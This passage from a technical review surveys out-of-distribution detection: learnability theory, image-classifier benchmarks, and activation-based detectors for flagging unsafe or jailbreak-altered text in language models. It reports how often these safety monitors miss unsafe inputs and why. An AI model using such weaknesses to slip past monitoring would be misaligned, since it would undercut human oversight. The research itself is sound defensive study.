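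Zhang and colleagues doubt this explanation and blame errors in the models instead. They argue that house numbers could have a high true density only if the process behind CIFAR-10 could produce them, and nobody would expect to draw one even from an infinite sample. Le Lan and Dinh object that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to the images makes every picture possible. That is true, but it wouldn't make house numbers more probable than photographs of animals, so model error seems the better explanation for these cases. Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that flows learn local correlations between pixels also supports this explanation.

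A typicality test can still catch activations that are suspiciously close to the trusted mean. But like density, it depends on the choice of coordinates. In coordinates that make the density uniform, every input has exactly the average log-density, so every input passes.

### When a detector can learn from normal data

Whether anomalies overlap with normal inputs also affects whether a detector can learn its task. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies this using probably approximately correct (PAC) learning theory, which describes when an algorithm can get close to the lowest achievable error given enough examples.

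Their framework pairs each distribution of normal inputs with a distribution of OOD inputs. The algorithm must cope with every pair in some collection, but it sees only normal examples. It then picks a rule from a fixed family. If a share α of test inputs are OOD, the risk of a rule that only accepts or flags inputs is

(1 − α) × false positive rate + α × miss rate

In the full definition, misclassifying a normal input also counts as an error. OOD detection is learnable if some algorithm's expected risk approaches the lowest risk in the family as the number of examples grows. The same rate must hold for every pair in the collection and every α.

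Overlap makes this impossible in most cases. In the example with means of 0 and 2, the best threshold is 1 if half the inputs are anomalies, which still misclassifies 16% of inputs. If 10% are anomalies, the best threshold is 2.1. The normal examples look the same in both situations, so no algorithm can learn from them which threshold to use. Fang and colleagues formalized this by proving that if the collection contains every possible pair, OOD detection is not learnable for any family that includes more than one way of dividing inputs into normal and OOD.

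Measuring the detector by AUROC, which doesn't depend on α, doesn't solve the problem. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for AUROC. For example, a detector must give larger values higher scores if the anomalies are centred on 2, but smaller values higher scores if they are centred on −2, and there is no way to tell from normal data which kind will appear.

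Detection can fail even when the normal and OOD distributions don't overlap. A finite trusted set leaves gaps between its examples, which could contain unseen normal inputs or OOD ones. Fang and colleagues proved that detection is unlearnable over the full set of non-overlapping pairs of distributions if the family of detectors has a finite VC dimension (a measure of how flexibly it can label points), can flag any given input, and can accept infinitely many inputs. Ordinary neural networks usually have a finite VC dimension, which normally helps learning.

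Some restrictions make detection learnable again. For fully connected networks and pairs of normal and OOD distributions that don't overlap, it is learnable exactly when there are only finitely many possible inputs. Digital data always meets this condition in principle, but the number of possible inputs is usually far too large for the result to help in practice. If there are only finitely many possible normal distributions, the requirement is what Fang and colleagues call compatibility, which means that for each normal distribution, a single rule must come close to the best achievable performance both on normal inputs and on every OOD distribution that might accompany them. They think far-OOD images, which have clearly different content and style, can satisfy such conditions, but they advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

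Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reach more optimistic conclusions by letting the number of examples needed depend on the particular normal distribution. Detection is then learnable if there is a minimum gap τ between normal and OOD inputs. Non-overlap alone is not enough, which disproves a conjecture from the earlier work. Their algorithm accepts an input only if it could not be OOD given the examples seen so far. With a gap of τ, this means accepting any input within τ of a trusted example, which is a nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1. They also found positive results when the density of the normal or the OOD inputs cannot change too abruptly. They suggest that detectors may do well in practice because real data and benchmarks have properties like these.

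### Do common methods answer the wrong question?

A difference between normal and OOD inputs helps detection only if the model's features preserve it. Li and colleagues argue that they often don't, because a classifier learns only what separates its training classes. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then used Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because training had never required the network to distinguish dogs from cats.

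In their view, detectors that use features test whether an input's features are far from those seen in training, and detectors that use a classifier's confidence test whether the classifier is uncertain about the label. Neither tests whether the input came from a different distribution. For instance, a classifier can be uncertain about a photograph that contains several familiar objects, even though the photograph is normal.

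One study separated two sources of error in feature-based methods. The first was information missing from the features, which the study measured by training a linear classifier on labelled normal and OOD examples that a real detector would not have. Even with the largest model tested, this classifier fell more than 5% short of the possible AUROC on a hard near-OOD benchmark. The second was irrelevant features. Selecting the best principal components for each OOD dataset raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average, but components chosen for one dataset made detection worse on others.

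A more flexible classifier, or one that read other layers, might have reduced the first error, which Li and colleagues call irreducible. Their labelled classifier was linear and read only the features just before the output. The second error is harder to avoid because the useful directions depend on q, which is the Neyman–Pearson problem again. Adding an "anything else" class during training doesn't remove it. When Li and colleagues trained such a class on cups and skyscrapers, the model assigned bottles and cans to it but not hamsters, which resembled porcupines, one of the normal classes.

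*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) comes closest to a reply. It mostly agrees with them but shows that some apparent failures come from faulty benchmarks. One widely used test included a class from the model's training data in its out-of-distribution set. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911.

The critique applies less to mechanistic anomaly detection, which aims to detect when the model is doing something unusual. If a network processes an image of a dog exactly as it processes images of cats, its answer may be wrong, but there is no unusual mechanism to find. Irrelevant features, however, are still just as much of a problem.

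### Many dimensions and local sparsity

Irrelevant features matter more as their number grows, and adding features also makes normal data harder to cover with examples. Suppose normal inputs fill the range from 0 to 10 on every feature, and a nearest-neighbour detector accepts anything within a distance of 1 from a trusted example. Five well-placed examples are enough to cover one feature, but covering ten features takes at least 3.9 billion. Detectors for language models can work only because activations do not fill their space in this way.

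A sparse autoencoder might describe an activation with about 100 active features out of 16,384. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) argue that neighbouring activations share most of their active features, a property they call local sparsity. A detector then has to deal with only a small number of features near any one normal input.

Ignoring the rest matters because irrelevant variation can hide a clear signal, as in the earlier example with 1,000 features. Chen and colleagues show that this happens even when the irrelevant features are weak and rarely active. In their example, distance measured on one useful feature has an AUROC of 1, but adding 10,000 of these irrelevant features lowers it to about 0.66.

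Their theorem concerns a detector that groups safe examples into K clusters and keeps only the k SAE features most often active on safe data. It scores an input by its distance from the nearest cluster centre on those features. The theorem compares the detector fitted to n safe examples with the one that unlimited safe data would produce. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of new safe inputs on which the two disagree is at most

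η + L · [ρ + √(2s/(nπ)) · (v + B√(2 log(4K/δ)))]

Here s is the largest number of kept features that vary within any one cluster, and π is the share of safe inputs in the smallest cluster. The quantity v limits the typical distance from a cluster's centre, B limits the greatest distance, and L limits how many safe inputs score close to the threshold. The clustering errors are η, the share of new safe inputs assigned to the wrong cluster, and ρ, the resulting error in the centres.

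If the clusters are about equal in size, the number of examples needed for a given sampling error grows in proportion to K × s. It is therefore linear in local sparsity, provided v, B and L stay bounded. The total number of SAE features, d, appears only in a separate condition for choosing the right k features:

n ≥ (8/γ²) log(4d/δ)

where γ is the difference in frequency between the last feature kept and the first one dropped. With d = 16,384, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.05, this requires about 45,000 examples, and doubling d adds only about 2,200. But γ has a much larger effect. At γ = 0.01 the requirement is 1.1 million, more than five times the roughly 206,000 safe examples that Chen and colleagues had for each model. With thousands of features ranked by frequency, neighbouring ones may easily be closer than that. The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, so a detector with a slightly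 wrong set of features might still work well.

The theorem also assumes independent safe examples, values of K and k chosen in advance, and an SAE that is fixed or trained on separate data. It does not show that the clustering errors shrink. The clustering uses all the SAE features, so η and ρ could reintroduce a stronger dependence on dimension.

The theorem also does not guarantee that the detector will catch anything unsafe. Chen and colleagues say that detection depends on the unsafe distribution and cannot follow from local sparsity alone. For example, if harmful requests activate a feature that is almost never active on safe data, the detector will miss this signal because it will have dropped the feature.

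False alarms are easier to bound. If the operator sets the threshold using m further safe examples, the true false positive rate exceeds the target by at most √(log(2/δ)/(2m)), with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, with 10,000 examples and a target of 5%, the true rate is at most 6.4% with probability at least 95% (δ = 0.05). The bound holds for any kind of anomaly, as long as future safe inputs come from the same distribution as the examples used to set the threshold.

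## Experiments with image classifiers

In theory, no anomaly score suits every kind of anomaly. Experiments with image classifiers show how much this matters in practice, because researchers can take as many labelled anomalies as they want from a second image dataset.

### One dataset against another

In the standard design, researchers train a classifier on one dataset, which they treat as normal, and fit each detector to the same training images. They then score new images from that dataset and from one with different classes, and compute the AUROC.

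*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested about 40 methods on a common list of dataset pairs. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the near anomalies include the bottles and apples of CIFAR-100, and the far ones are handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. This division by content doesn't work for ImageNet, because its photographs cover 1,000 very diverse classes. For ImageNet, OpenOOD instead classifies a dataset as near if existing detectors do badly on it, so the finding that near anomalies are harder to detect follows from the definition.

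Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier avoid this circularity by measuring the distance between datasets with CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and then sorting the anomalies into near, mid and far. An image's category can depend on the classifier's training data. House numbers, for example, are mid for a CIFAR-10 classifier but far for one trained on Tiny ImageNet.

Many papers also report FPR@95. Müller and Hein, for example, set the threshold so that 95% of normal images pass and report the share of anomalies that also pass. They call this share a false positive rate because they count normal images as positives. If anomalies are counted as positives instead, the same number is the miss rate at a false positive rate of 5%.

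A high AUROC shows that an anomaly score separates two image datasets, but the score may reflect differences in cameras, cropping or image processing rather than the new classes. OpenOOD leaves out two older test sets because obvious artefacts in their images made detection trivial. CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 is a fairer test of new classes because both datasets come from the same larger collection.

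A low AUROC can also mislead if some of the supposed anomalies show normal objects. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek et al., 2026) compared 11 popular test sets with smaller samples from which earlier researchers had removed such images. With the large classifier EVA02-L and the best anomaly score for each set, the average miss rate was 22.6% on the full sets and 12.2% on the cleaned samples. On one set of animal and plant species, it fell from 40% to 15%.

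Rozumnyi and colleagues then looked for anomalies inside ImageNet. Among its 50,000 validation images they found 655 that belong to none of the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb (a small freshwater fish) that ImageNet labels an electric ray. These images were collected in the same way as the normal ones, so a detector can't pick them out by recognising a different source.

The best of 21 scores on EVA02-L missed 65% of the 655 pictures, compared with 17% on NINCO, an earlier test set whose makers checked every image by hand. Some of this gap comes from selection, because each of the 655 pictures had already fooled the people who labelled ImageNet. The best AUROC was 0.84, about the same as the 0.83 on another test set where the best miss rate was 48%. Detectors with similar AUROCs can therefore have very different miss rates.

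### From softmax confidence to nearest neighbours

The usual baseline is softmax confidence, which Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed for this purpose in 2017. An image classifier computes a logit for each class, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. An image gets a higher anomaly score when the largest of these probabilities is lower. Computing the score doesn't require access to the network's internals or fitting anything to trusted data.

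In 2018, Lee and colleagues used the classifier's internal features instead of its output, scoring each input by the Mahalanobis distance from its features to the nearest class mean. They combined distances from several layers, but later researchers mostly used only the features just before the output.

The energy score, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020, returned to the output but kept information that softmax discards. For logits l₁, l₂ and so on, it is

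−log(e^(l₁) + e^(l₂) + …)

Suppose one image has logits of 2, 0 and 0, and another has 12, 10 and 10. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so it gives both images a top probability of 0.79. The first image's lower logits give it a higher energy score, −2.2 compared with −12.2, so it counts as more anomalous.

Two years later, Sun and colleagues proposed a nearest-neighbour score that again used the features but did not assume they were Gaussian. The table gives AUROCs from OpenOOD for these four scores and three others. The networks are ResNets, a standard family of convolutional image classifiers.

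| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Energy | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Mahalanobis, last features only | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
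| ASH | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.96 |

The energy score clearly beats softmax confidence only on far anomalies for ImageNet. Nearest neighbours has the best results in the table on CIFAR-10 but does worse than softmax confidence on near anomalies for ImageNet. ASH, which removes or rescales many of the activations before computing the energy, has the best results on ImageNet but does worse than softmax confidence on CIFAR-10.

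The multi-layer version of Mahalanobis distance does worst in every column, despite the strong results in Lee and colleagues' paper. Tuning may explain part of this gap. Zhang, Yang and colleagues point out that the settings in several earlier papers, including Lee and colleagues', were chosen using test anomalies, while those in OpenOOD are chosen using anomalies from other classes.

### Correcting for feature length

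On ImageNet, Mahalanobis distance does well with some networks and badly with others that are just as accurate. In a comparison by Müller and Hein, it missed 31% of NINCO's anomalies with one vision transformer and 58% with another, SwinV2-B, which classifies ImageNet slightly better. They traced much of the difference to the lengths of the feature vectors. In SwinV2-B, images with longer feature vectors had higher anomaly scores, whether or not they were anomalies.

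A two-feature example shows how this happens. Suppose one class has its mean at (10, 0), with a standard deviation of 3 along the first axis and 1 along the second. An anomaly at (4, 3) has a Mahalanobis distance of 3.6. A normal image with an unusually long vector, at (15.7, 3.2), has a distance of 3.7, so it looks slightly more anomalous. Yet its vector is only 12 degrees from the class mean, compared with 37 degrees for the anomaly.

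Müller and Hein's fix, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its length before fitting the Gaussians and before scoring. The two vectors become (0.8, 0.6) and (0.98, 0.20), and only the anomaly is far from the class's usual direction. The method assumes that all classes share one covariance matrix, and scaling also makes their spreads more similar. With SwinV2-B, the miss rate on NINCO fell from 58% to 31%.

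Across 44 ImageNet classifiers and five of OpenOOD's anomaly sets, Mahalanobis++ lowered the average miss rate of the original Mahalanobis distance from 42.5% to 34.9%. Softmax confidence and energy both missed about 53%, and nearest neighbours missed 49%. The original distance can also score a plain black picture as normal, because the picture produces weak activations and hence a short feature vector. On 17 sets of simple synthetic images like this, tested with three networks, the original method missed at least 10% of the images in 5, 10 or 14 sets, depending on the network, while Mahalanobis++ did so in none.

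Scaling made the average worse for three of the 44 classifiers. Two of them were vision transformers whose feature lengths already varied about as much as a Gaussian predicts, so there was little to correct. For these networks, length may carry some useful information that scaling removes.

### The geometry of normal data

Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, treat the amount of scaling as adjustable. They replace a feature vector z with

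z / ‖z‖^β

where ‖z‖ is its length. Setting β to 0 leaves the vector alone, and setting it to 1 gives Mahalanobis++. Two vectors with lengths 4 and 16 become 2 and 4 at β = 0.5, and 8 and 64 at β = −0.5. The best β varied widely between networks and anomaly sets, and was sometimes negative.

To choose β without using anomalous examples, they looked for properties of normal features that correlate with good detection. One is local intrinsic dimensionality, roughly the number of directions in which the data spreads out around a typical point. The other is how steeply the variance within classes falls from one principal component to the next. Across networks, detection tended to be better when the product of these two quantities was lower.

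Their rule computes this product for a range of β values and picks the most pronounced peak or trough. It beat both β = 0 and β = 1 on seven of 12 transformers. The average FPR@95 was 37.2% for the original distance, 36.0% for Mahalanobis++ and 35.3% for the rule, so most of the gain came from scaling features to length one.

The theory behind the rule is also incomplete. Lower products are better when comparing networks, but within one network the rule usually picks the β with the highest product. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern across networks need not hold within each one. They offer another explanation, based on how much the scores of normal images vary, in which β can have opposite effects in different networks.

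The analysis of individual principal components is more informative about why detectors disagree. Some networks needed only a few high-variance components for good detection, while others needed nearly all the components. One vision transformer did best with mainly the low-variance components. The earlier disagreement over which directions contain the signal may therefore come from differences between networks as well as between anomalies.

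### Training can reverse the ranking

In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) used a single architecture to isolate the effect of training. They tested 21 anomaly scores on 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but with different methods, using eight anomaly sets. The type of anomaly explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The match between score and network explained another 21%, far more than the choice of score or network did by itself.

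More accurate classifiers were not reliably better at detecting anomalies. The average AUROC rose with accuracy up to about 76%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, then fell slightly. Training on blends of two images, which some methods use to raise accuracy further, brings the features closer together and narrows the range of the highest logits, so normal images and anomalies overlap more.

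ASH and two similar scores were the best or close to it on the original ResNet-50, which their developers probably used to design them. Networks trained in newer ways have different activation patterns, and the scores' rules for trimming and rescaling activations no longer suit them. The effect can be large. On OpenOOD's ResNet-50, with 76% accuracy, ASH easily beats Mahalanobis distance. Müller and Hein used the same five anomaly sets with a ResNet-50 that has 81% accuracy, and found that a version of ASH missed 80% of anomalies while Mahalanobis distance missed 50%.

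Krumpl and colleagues also checked which normal images were hard to distinguish from anomalies. Softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.91 when they compared anomalies only with normal images that the classifier had labelled correctly, but 0.68 when they used only misclassified ones. For nearest neighbours, the figures were 0.89 and 0.84. Low confidence on a misclassified normal image is a false alarm if the goal is to find new classes, but a useful warning if the goal is to catch classification errors.

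Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also varied the architecture, comparing 22 scores on classifiers trained on four datasets of small images. With VGG-13, an older convolutional network, energy and the highest logit did best on near anomalies, while scores based on class means or decision boundaries were more competitive on far ones. With fine-tuned vision transformers, many of the best scores measured how much of a feature vector is lost when only the main principal components are kept.

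A possible reason is that the network's class means align more closely with the weights of its last layer in VGG-13 than in the transformers. On a measure of mismatch between the two, where 0 means perfect alignment, VGG-13 scored between 0.03 and 0.13 and the transformers between 0.85 and 1.27. This would make the distance to a class mean more informative for VGG-13, while a score for the transformers would have to use other structure in the data.

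The predictor uses these measurements to shortlist scoring rules for a new network. It succeeded partly because the shortlist was long, with about eight of the 22 rules. On far anomalies, the best single fixed rule fell short of the best available rule by 2.57 points on the study's error measure. The shortfall was 1.43 points for the best rule on a random shortlist of the same size and 0.50 points for the best rule on the predicted shortlist. More than half of the improvement therefore came from having about eight rules to choose from. On ImageNet classifiers and fine-tuned transformers, the predicted shortlists did about as well as random ones.

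### Do larger pretrained models make the choice unimportant?

Most of these classifiers were trained on labelled images, and many of the scores also need labels. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) asked whether large pretrained models remove the need for labels. For images, they used three sizes of DINOv3, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images, and left its weights unchanged. They compared two detectors fitted to unlabelled normal data.

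The first was Mahalanobis distance from a single overall mean. The second, ReSCOPED, looks at the shape of the density close to each input. It trains a small diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise, on the features of normal data. From this network it estimates s, the gradient of the log-density at an input, and κ, minus the sum of its second derivatives. It then computes

T = ‖s‖² / κ

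For d independent Gaussian features with mean 0 and variance 1, s is −x and κ is d, so T is the squared distance from the mean divided by d. Typical inputs have a T near 1, and an input unusually close to the mean has a T near 0. The anomaly score is high when T takes a value that is rare on normal data, so this is a kind of typicality test.

The hardest image test used 200 ImageNet classes as normal data, with NINCO and another near-OOD set as anomalies. Across three DINOv3 models, from smallest to largest, Mahalanobis distance had average AUROCs of 0.71, 0.80, and 0.89, while ReSCOPED had 0.61, 0.83, and 0.88. Mahalanobis distance led by 0.093 with the smallest model but by only 0.005 with the largest. In the same setting, OpenOOD's version of Mahalanobis distance, which uses class labels and a small ResNet trained on those classes, had an AUROC of 0.62.

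Barkley and colleagues saw a similar pattern in text with Qwen3, a family of language models. In one test, the task was to spot requests that a digital assistant does not support. As the model grew from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the AUROC rose from 0.856 to 0.903 for Mahalanobis distance and from 0.856 to 0.900 for ReSCOPED. In the other test, the task was to separate film reviews from other kinds of text. ReSCOPED rose from 0.764 to 0.949, nearly matching Mahalanobis distance, which rose from 0.939 to 0.951.

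So labels and fine-tuning are not always necessary. But larger models did not always help. On the film reviews, Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.965 with the much older BERT, higher than with any of the Qwen3 models. With CIFAR-10 as normal data and house numbers as anomalies, its AUROC fell slightly with larger DINOv3 models, from 0.997 to 0.983.

DINOv3 learned from about 1.7 billion images, which almost certainly included many of the classes used as new in these tests. A high AUROC therefore shows that the model can tell familiar classes apart, and it may do less well on classes it has never seen.

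Barkley and colleagues conclude that the choice of detector matters less as models grow, but their evidence covers only two detectors. Rozumnyi and colleagues still found large differences between detectors using a 7-billion-parameter DINOv3, far larger than any model Barkley and colleagues tested, with a labelled output layer on top. On their 655 anomalies from inside ImageNet, the miss rate ranged from 64% for the relative version of Mahalanobis++ to 93% for ordinary Mahalanobis distance and 94% for a version of ASH. The choice of score may stop mattering on tests where the features make the anomalies obvious, but still matter where the anomalies are harder to detect.

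### Which results carry over

The ranking of softmax confidence, energy, Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours changes with the network and dataset. The most consistent result is that scaling features to length one improves Mahalanobis distance on ImageNet. Mahalanobis++, which uses this scaling, was the best method for 30 of Müller and Hein's 44 classifiers, and it or its relative version had the lowest miss rate for six of the eight that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that on smaller images it usually beat the original distance but rarely ranked among the best scores.

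It is uncertain whether these results hold outside ordinary photographs. *SABRE* (2026) found that, with several models related to CLIP, a detector that ranked near the top in one domain could rank near the bottom in another. It proposes choosing the detector using a few labelled examples from the data the system receives in use. This drops the requirement to work from trusted data alone. In predicting the properties of materials, every unsupervised detector that *MOOD* (2026) tested had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance.

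Another experiment by Rozumnyi and colleagues suggests that detection can fail even when a model's features are adequate. They used eight vision-language models, which classify a picture by comparing it with written class names. Scores based only on ImageNet's 1,000 names missed an average of 78% of the 655 anomalies. Adding the names of similar things outside ImageNet, which a language model had generated for each class, reduced this to 59%. With the anomalies' true names added, the models missed only 14%. The features contained most of the information needed to find these anomalies, but using it depended on having the right names.

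## Experiments with unfamiliar and unsafe text

An image classifier's training classes define what counts as normal, but language models have no such classes. They learn from text on almost every subject, so few prompts are entirely new to them. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) add in *AP-OOD* that much of the training text is proprietary and that training now has several phases, which makes it unclear what distribution a new input should be compared with.

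Researchers define normal text by choosing a trusted set, which determines what a high anomaly score means. If the trusted set contains news articles, a recipe is an anomaly. If it contains harmless requests, harmful requests may be anomalies, but harmless requests on a new topic or in an unusual style may be too.

Without classes, a detector can use perplexity or activations, but not softmax confidence or the distance to the nearest class mean. Perplexity is higher when the model assigns lower probability to the tokens in a text. A language model computes an activation vector for every token, but most scoring rules need one vector per text.

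### Turning many tokens into one score

In later work on summarization and translation, Ren and colleagues averaged the token vectors and applied Mahalanobis distance to the result. Averaging can erase the anomaly. In an example from Hofmann and colleagues, each text has two tokens with two features each. The tokens are near (1, 1) and (−1, −1) in normal texts, and near (−1, 1) and (1, −1) in anomalous texts. Normal and anomalous texts both average to about (0, 0), so no score computed from the average can separate them.

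The AP-OOD method uses a weighted average instead. It learns a direction w and gives each token z a weight proportional to exp(β w·z), where β controls how strongly the weights favour tokens that point along w. It then measures how far the weighted average is from its usual value along w.

With w = (1, 1) and β = 1, w·z in a normal text is 2 for one token and −2 for the other, so their weights are 0.982 and 0.018 and the weighted average is 1.93. In an anomalous text, w·z is 0 for both tokens, so the average is 0. The usual value, computed the same way from all the trusted tokens, is 1.93, so the squared distance is 0 for the normal text and 3.7 for the anomalous one.

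The full method adds up squared distances along many learned directions. Training adjusts these directions so that trusted texts stay close to the usual value along them, and a penalty stops the directions from shrinking to zero. When β = 0, every token has the same weight. If there are also as many directions as features, the method reduces to Mahalanobis distance on the plain average.

Hofmann and colleagues tested AP-OOD on PEGASUS, a summarization model fine-tuned on BBC articles, using text from four other sources as anomalies. AP-OOD's average AUROC was 0.99, compared with 0.88 for Mahalanobis distance on averaged tokens. Almost all of the improvement came from the two collections of news from other publishers. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, AP-OOD raised the AUROC from 0.69 to 0.97 and, with 5% of normal texts flagged, reduced the share of missed anomalies from 92% to 13%. Mahalanobis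 distance already had an AUROC of 0.998 on casual dialogues because they were so different from news.

The gains were smaller for a model that translates English into French. AP-OOD raised the average AUROC over eight anomaly sets from 0.71 to 0.75, but still missed 75% of anomalies. Perplexity did about as well as Mahalanobis distance on translation, at 0.72, but reached only 0.64 on summarization. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that perplexity works better for translation because a sentence has few good translations, so uncertainty about the output is a sign of unfamiliar input. A model summarizing a familiar article can still be uncertain about the wording, because the article has many good summaries.

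CNN and BBC articles cover many of the same subjects, so the detector probably relied on differences in style and format. Detecting these differences can still be useful. Ren and colleagues found that a summarizer trained on BBC articles often output "All images are copyrighted" when given CNN articles.

An OOD score could warn of hallucinations like this one, where unfamiliar input leads the model to write something unrelated to the source. It is less suited to cases where the question is of a familiar kind but the model lacks the answer. Researchers have adapted several unsupervised scores to detect hallucinations, including distances between embeddings and estimates of how many dimensions nearby activations occupy. Chen and colleagues caution that a score designed to detect hallucinations may not work for unsafe text.

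### Rejecting harmful requests

In 2022, Bai and colleagues tried using anomaly detection for safety. They fitted their simplified relative Mahalanobis distance to a language model's activations on ordinary requests for help, then used it to separate new requests of this kind from ones crowdworkers wrote to provoke harmful answers. Detection improved with model size, up to the largest model tested (52 billion parameters). In the larger models, the middle layers worked best.

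Adding a few harmful examples improved the detector further. But the crowdworkers wrote the harmful and harmless requests for different tasks, so the requests differed in topic and tone as well as harmfulness. Success on this test therefore doesn't show how the detector would treat a harmless question about poisons.

Chen and colleagues ran a much broader test on six models with 1.5 to 26 billion parameters. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of the model's own response, so their detectors judge a completed exchange rather than the prompt alone. They fitted the detectors to 80% of each model's safe set, which included mathematics, programming, general knowledge and everyday instructions. The unsafe examples came from the benchmarks BeaverTails (harmful requests), ToxiGen (hateful language) and HarmBench (harmful requests that attackers have altered to get past a model's safety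 training).

FreqMask-KM, the simpler of their two detectors and the one their theorem describes, measures an input's distance from the nearest cluster centre on the most frequently active sparse autoencoder features. They used 50 to 200 clusters and kept 25 to 400 features, depending on the model. The anomaly score is the sum of the absolute differences between the input's feature values and the centre's. For example, if three kept features have values of 3, 0 and 1, and the centre has 2.5, 0.2 and 1, the score is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.7.

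The other detector, LearnedMask-LoRA, learns which features to keep for each cluster. For four of the six models, it also slightly adjusts the autoencoder for each cluster. Its score is the autoencoder's error when it reconstructs the activation from only the kept features. Both detectors rely on local sparsity, the idea that similar safe inputs use mostly the same few features.

The table compares them with three standard methods. A Gaussian mixture describes the safe data with several bell curves instead of one, and a one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around most of the data. The supervised probe was trained on labelled unsafe examples, so it shows what is possible with that extra information. The last column gives the average share of unsafe examples detected across the five models when 5% of safe examples are flagged.

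| Detector | Ministral 8B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | GPT-oss 20B | Gemma 4 26B | Detected at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreqMask-KM | 0.914 | 0.937 | 0.915 | 0.900 | 0.856 | 47% |
| LearnedMask-LoRA | 0.896 | 0.912 | 0.917 | 0.919 | 0.904 | 62% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.892 | 0.913 | 0.914 | 0.843 | 0.901 | 48% |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.881 | 0.906 | 0.942 | 0.925 | 0.861 | 61% |
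| One-class SVM | 0.829 | 0.841 | 0.885 | 0.850 | 0.886 | 44% |
| Supervised probe | 0.993 | 0.972 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.983 | 94% |

Anomaly detection works to some extent here, but the new detectors are only slightly better than the baselines. Their average AUROCs are 0.904 and 0.909, compared with 0.903 for the Gaussian mixture and 0.893 for Mahalanobis distance. The supervised probe's lead looks much larger at a fixed threshold than in AUROC. At a 5% false positive rate, LearnedMask-LoRA misses more than a third of unsafe examples on average, while the probe misses 6%.

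On the smallest model, Qwen2 1.5B, no unsupervised detector reached 0.80. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the model's representations. But a linear probe on the same autoencoder features reached 0.982, so the features contained enough information to identify unsafe examples, but those examples weren't far enough from the safe ones for an unsupervised detector to find them.

### Does local sparsity explain the results?

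The activations have the structure that the method assumes. In a typical Llama 3 cluster, 22 principal components account for 90% of the variance in the features that are most often active. Across all the safe data and all 16,384 features, reaching 90% takes 72 components. The figures for GPT-oss are 17.5 and 78.

It is less clear that detection depends on this structure. Keeping the most frequent features raised the AUROC from 0.781 to 0.900 on GPT-oss and from 0.766 to 0.856 on Gemma, the two largest models, but changed it by at most 0.014 on the other four. A version of FreqMask-KM that kept each cluster's own most frequent features should have suited local sparsity better, but its average AUROC was only 0.790, compared with 0.904 when all clusters shared one set of features. LearnedMask-LoRA works with separate sets, so the method of choosing them seems to matter.

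Chen and colleagues also found that the kept features active on most safe examples in a cluster were nearly the same set as those active on most unsafe ones. Unsafe examples differed mainly in how strongly they activated these features, so a detector that only counted newly active features among the kept ones would miss most of the signal. This comparison doesn't rule out differences in the thousands of features the detector had dropped.

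The choice of settings is a bigger problem for anyone without labelled anomalies. Chen and colleagues chose the settings for every detector by AUROC, which requires unsafe examples. An operator with only safe examples could easily have ended up with a much worse detector. FreqMask-KM had an AUROC of 0.914 on Ministral with 50 clusters, but about 0.77 with 25 or 100. On Qwen3, with 100 clusters, its AUROC fell from 0.915 to 0.378 when it kept 50 features instead of 200. Chen and colleagues chose layers by a rule of thumb instead of by AUROC. On Llama 3 this led them to layer 25, where the AUROC on HarmBench was 0.956, compared with 0.799 at layer 24.

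### Unfamiliar but harmless text

The safe set in these experiments included the harmless parts of BeaverTails and ToxiGen and the models' refusals of HarmBench attacks. This makes the test harder, because a detector can't succeed by treating everything from those benchmarks as unsafe. But it also gives the detector an advantage it would lack in use, since an operator doesn't know in advance which sources the harmful text will come from. For HarmBench, the detector may partly be distinguishing refusals from other responses.

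Chen and colleagues tested the detectors on unfamiliar harmless text by adding two datasets that were missing from the safe set. One asks for the most sensible ending to an everyday scenario, and the other contains ordinary requests for help. With the threshold set to flag 5% of familiar safe examples, FreqMask-KM flagged 12% of the new harmless examples on GPT-oss, 16% on Llama 3, and between 62% and 92% on the other four models. When the safe examples included the new ones, its AUROC ranged from 0.265 to 0.750 and was below 0.5 on three models. Much of the detector's score therefore reflects how unfamiliar the text is, whether or not it is dangerous.

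A small number of labels largely fixed this problem. Scores are on very different scales in different clusters. On Llama 3, the threshold that flags 5% of safe examples overall flagged none at all in 71 of the 98 clusters with at least ten safe examples, and more than half in 7 others. Chen and colleagues therefore replaced each score s with

a·s + b

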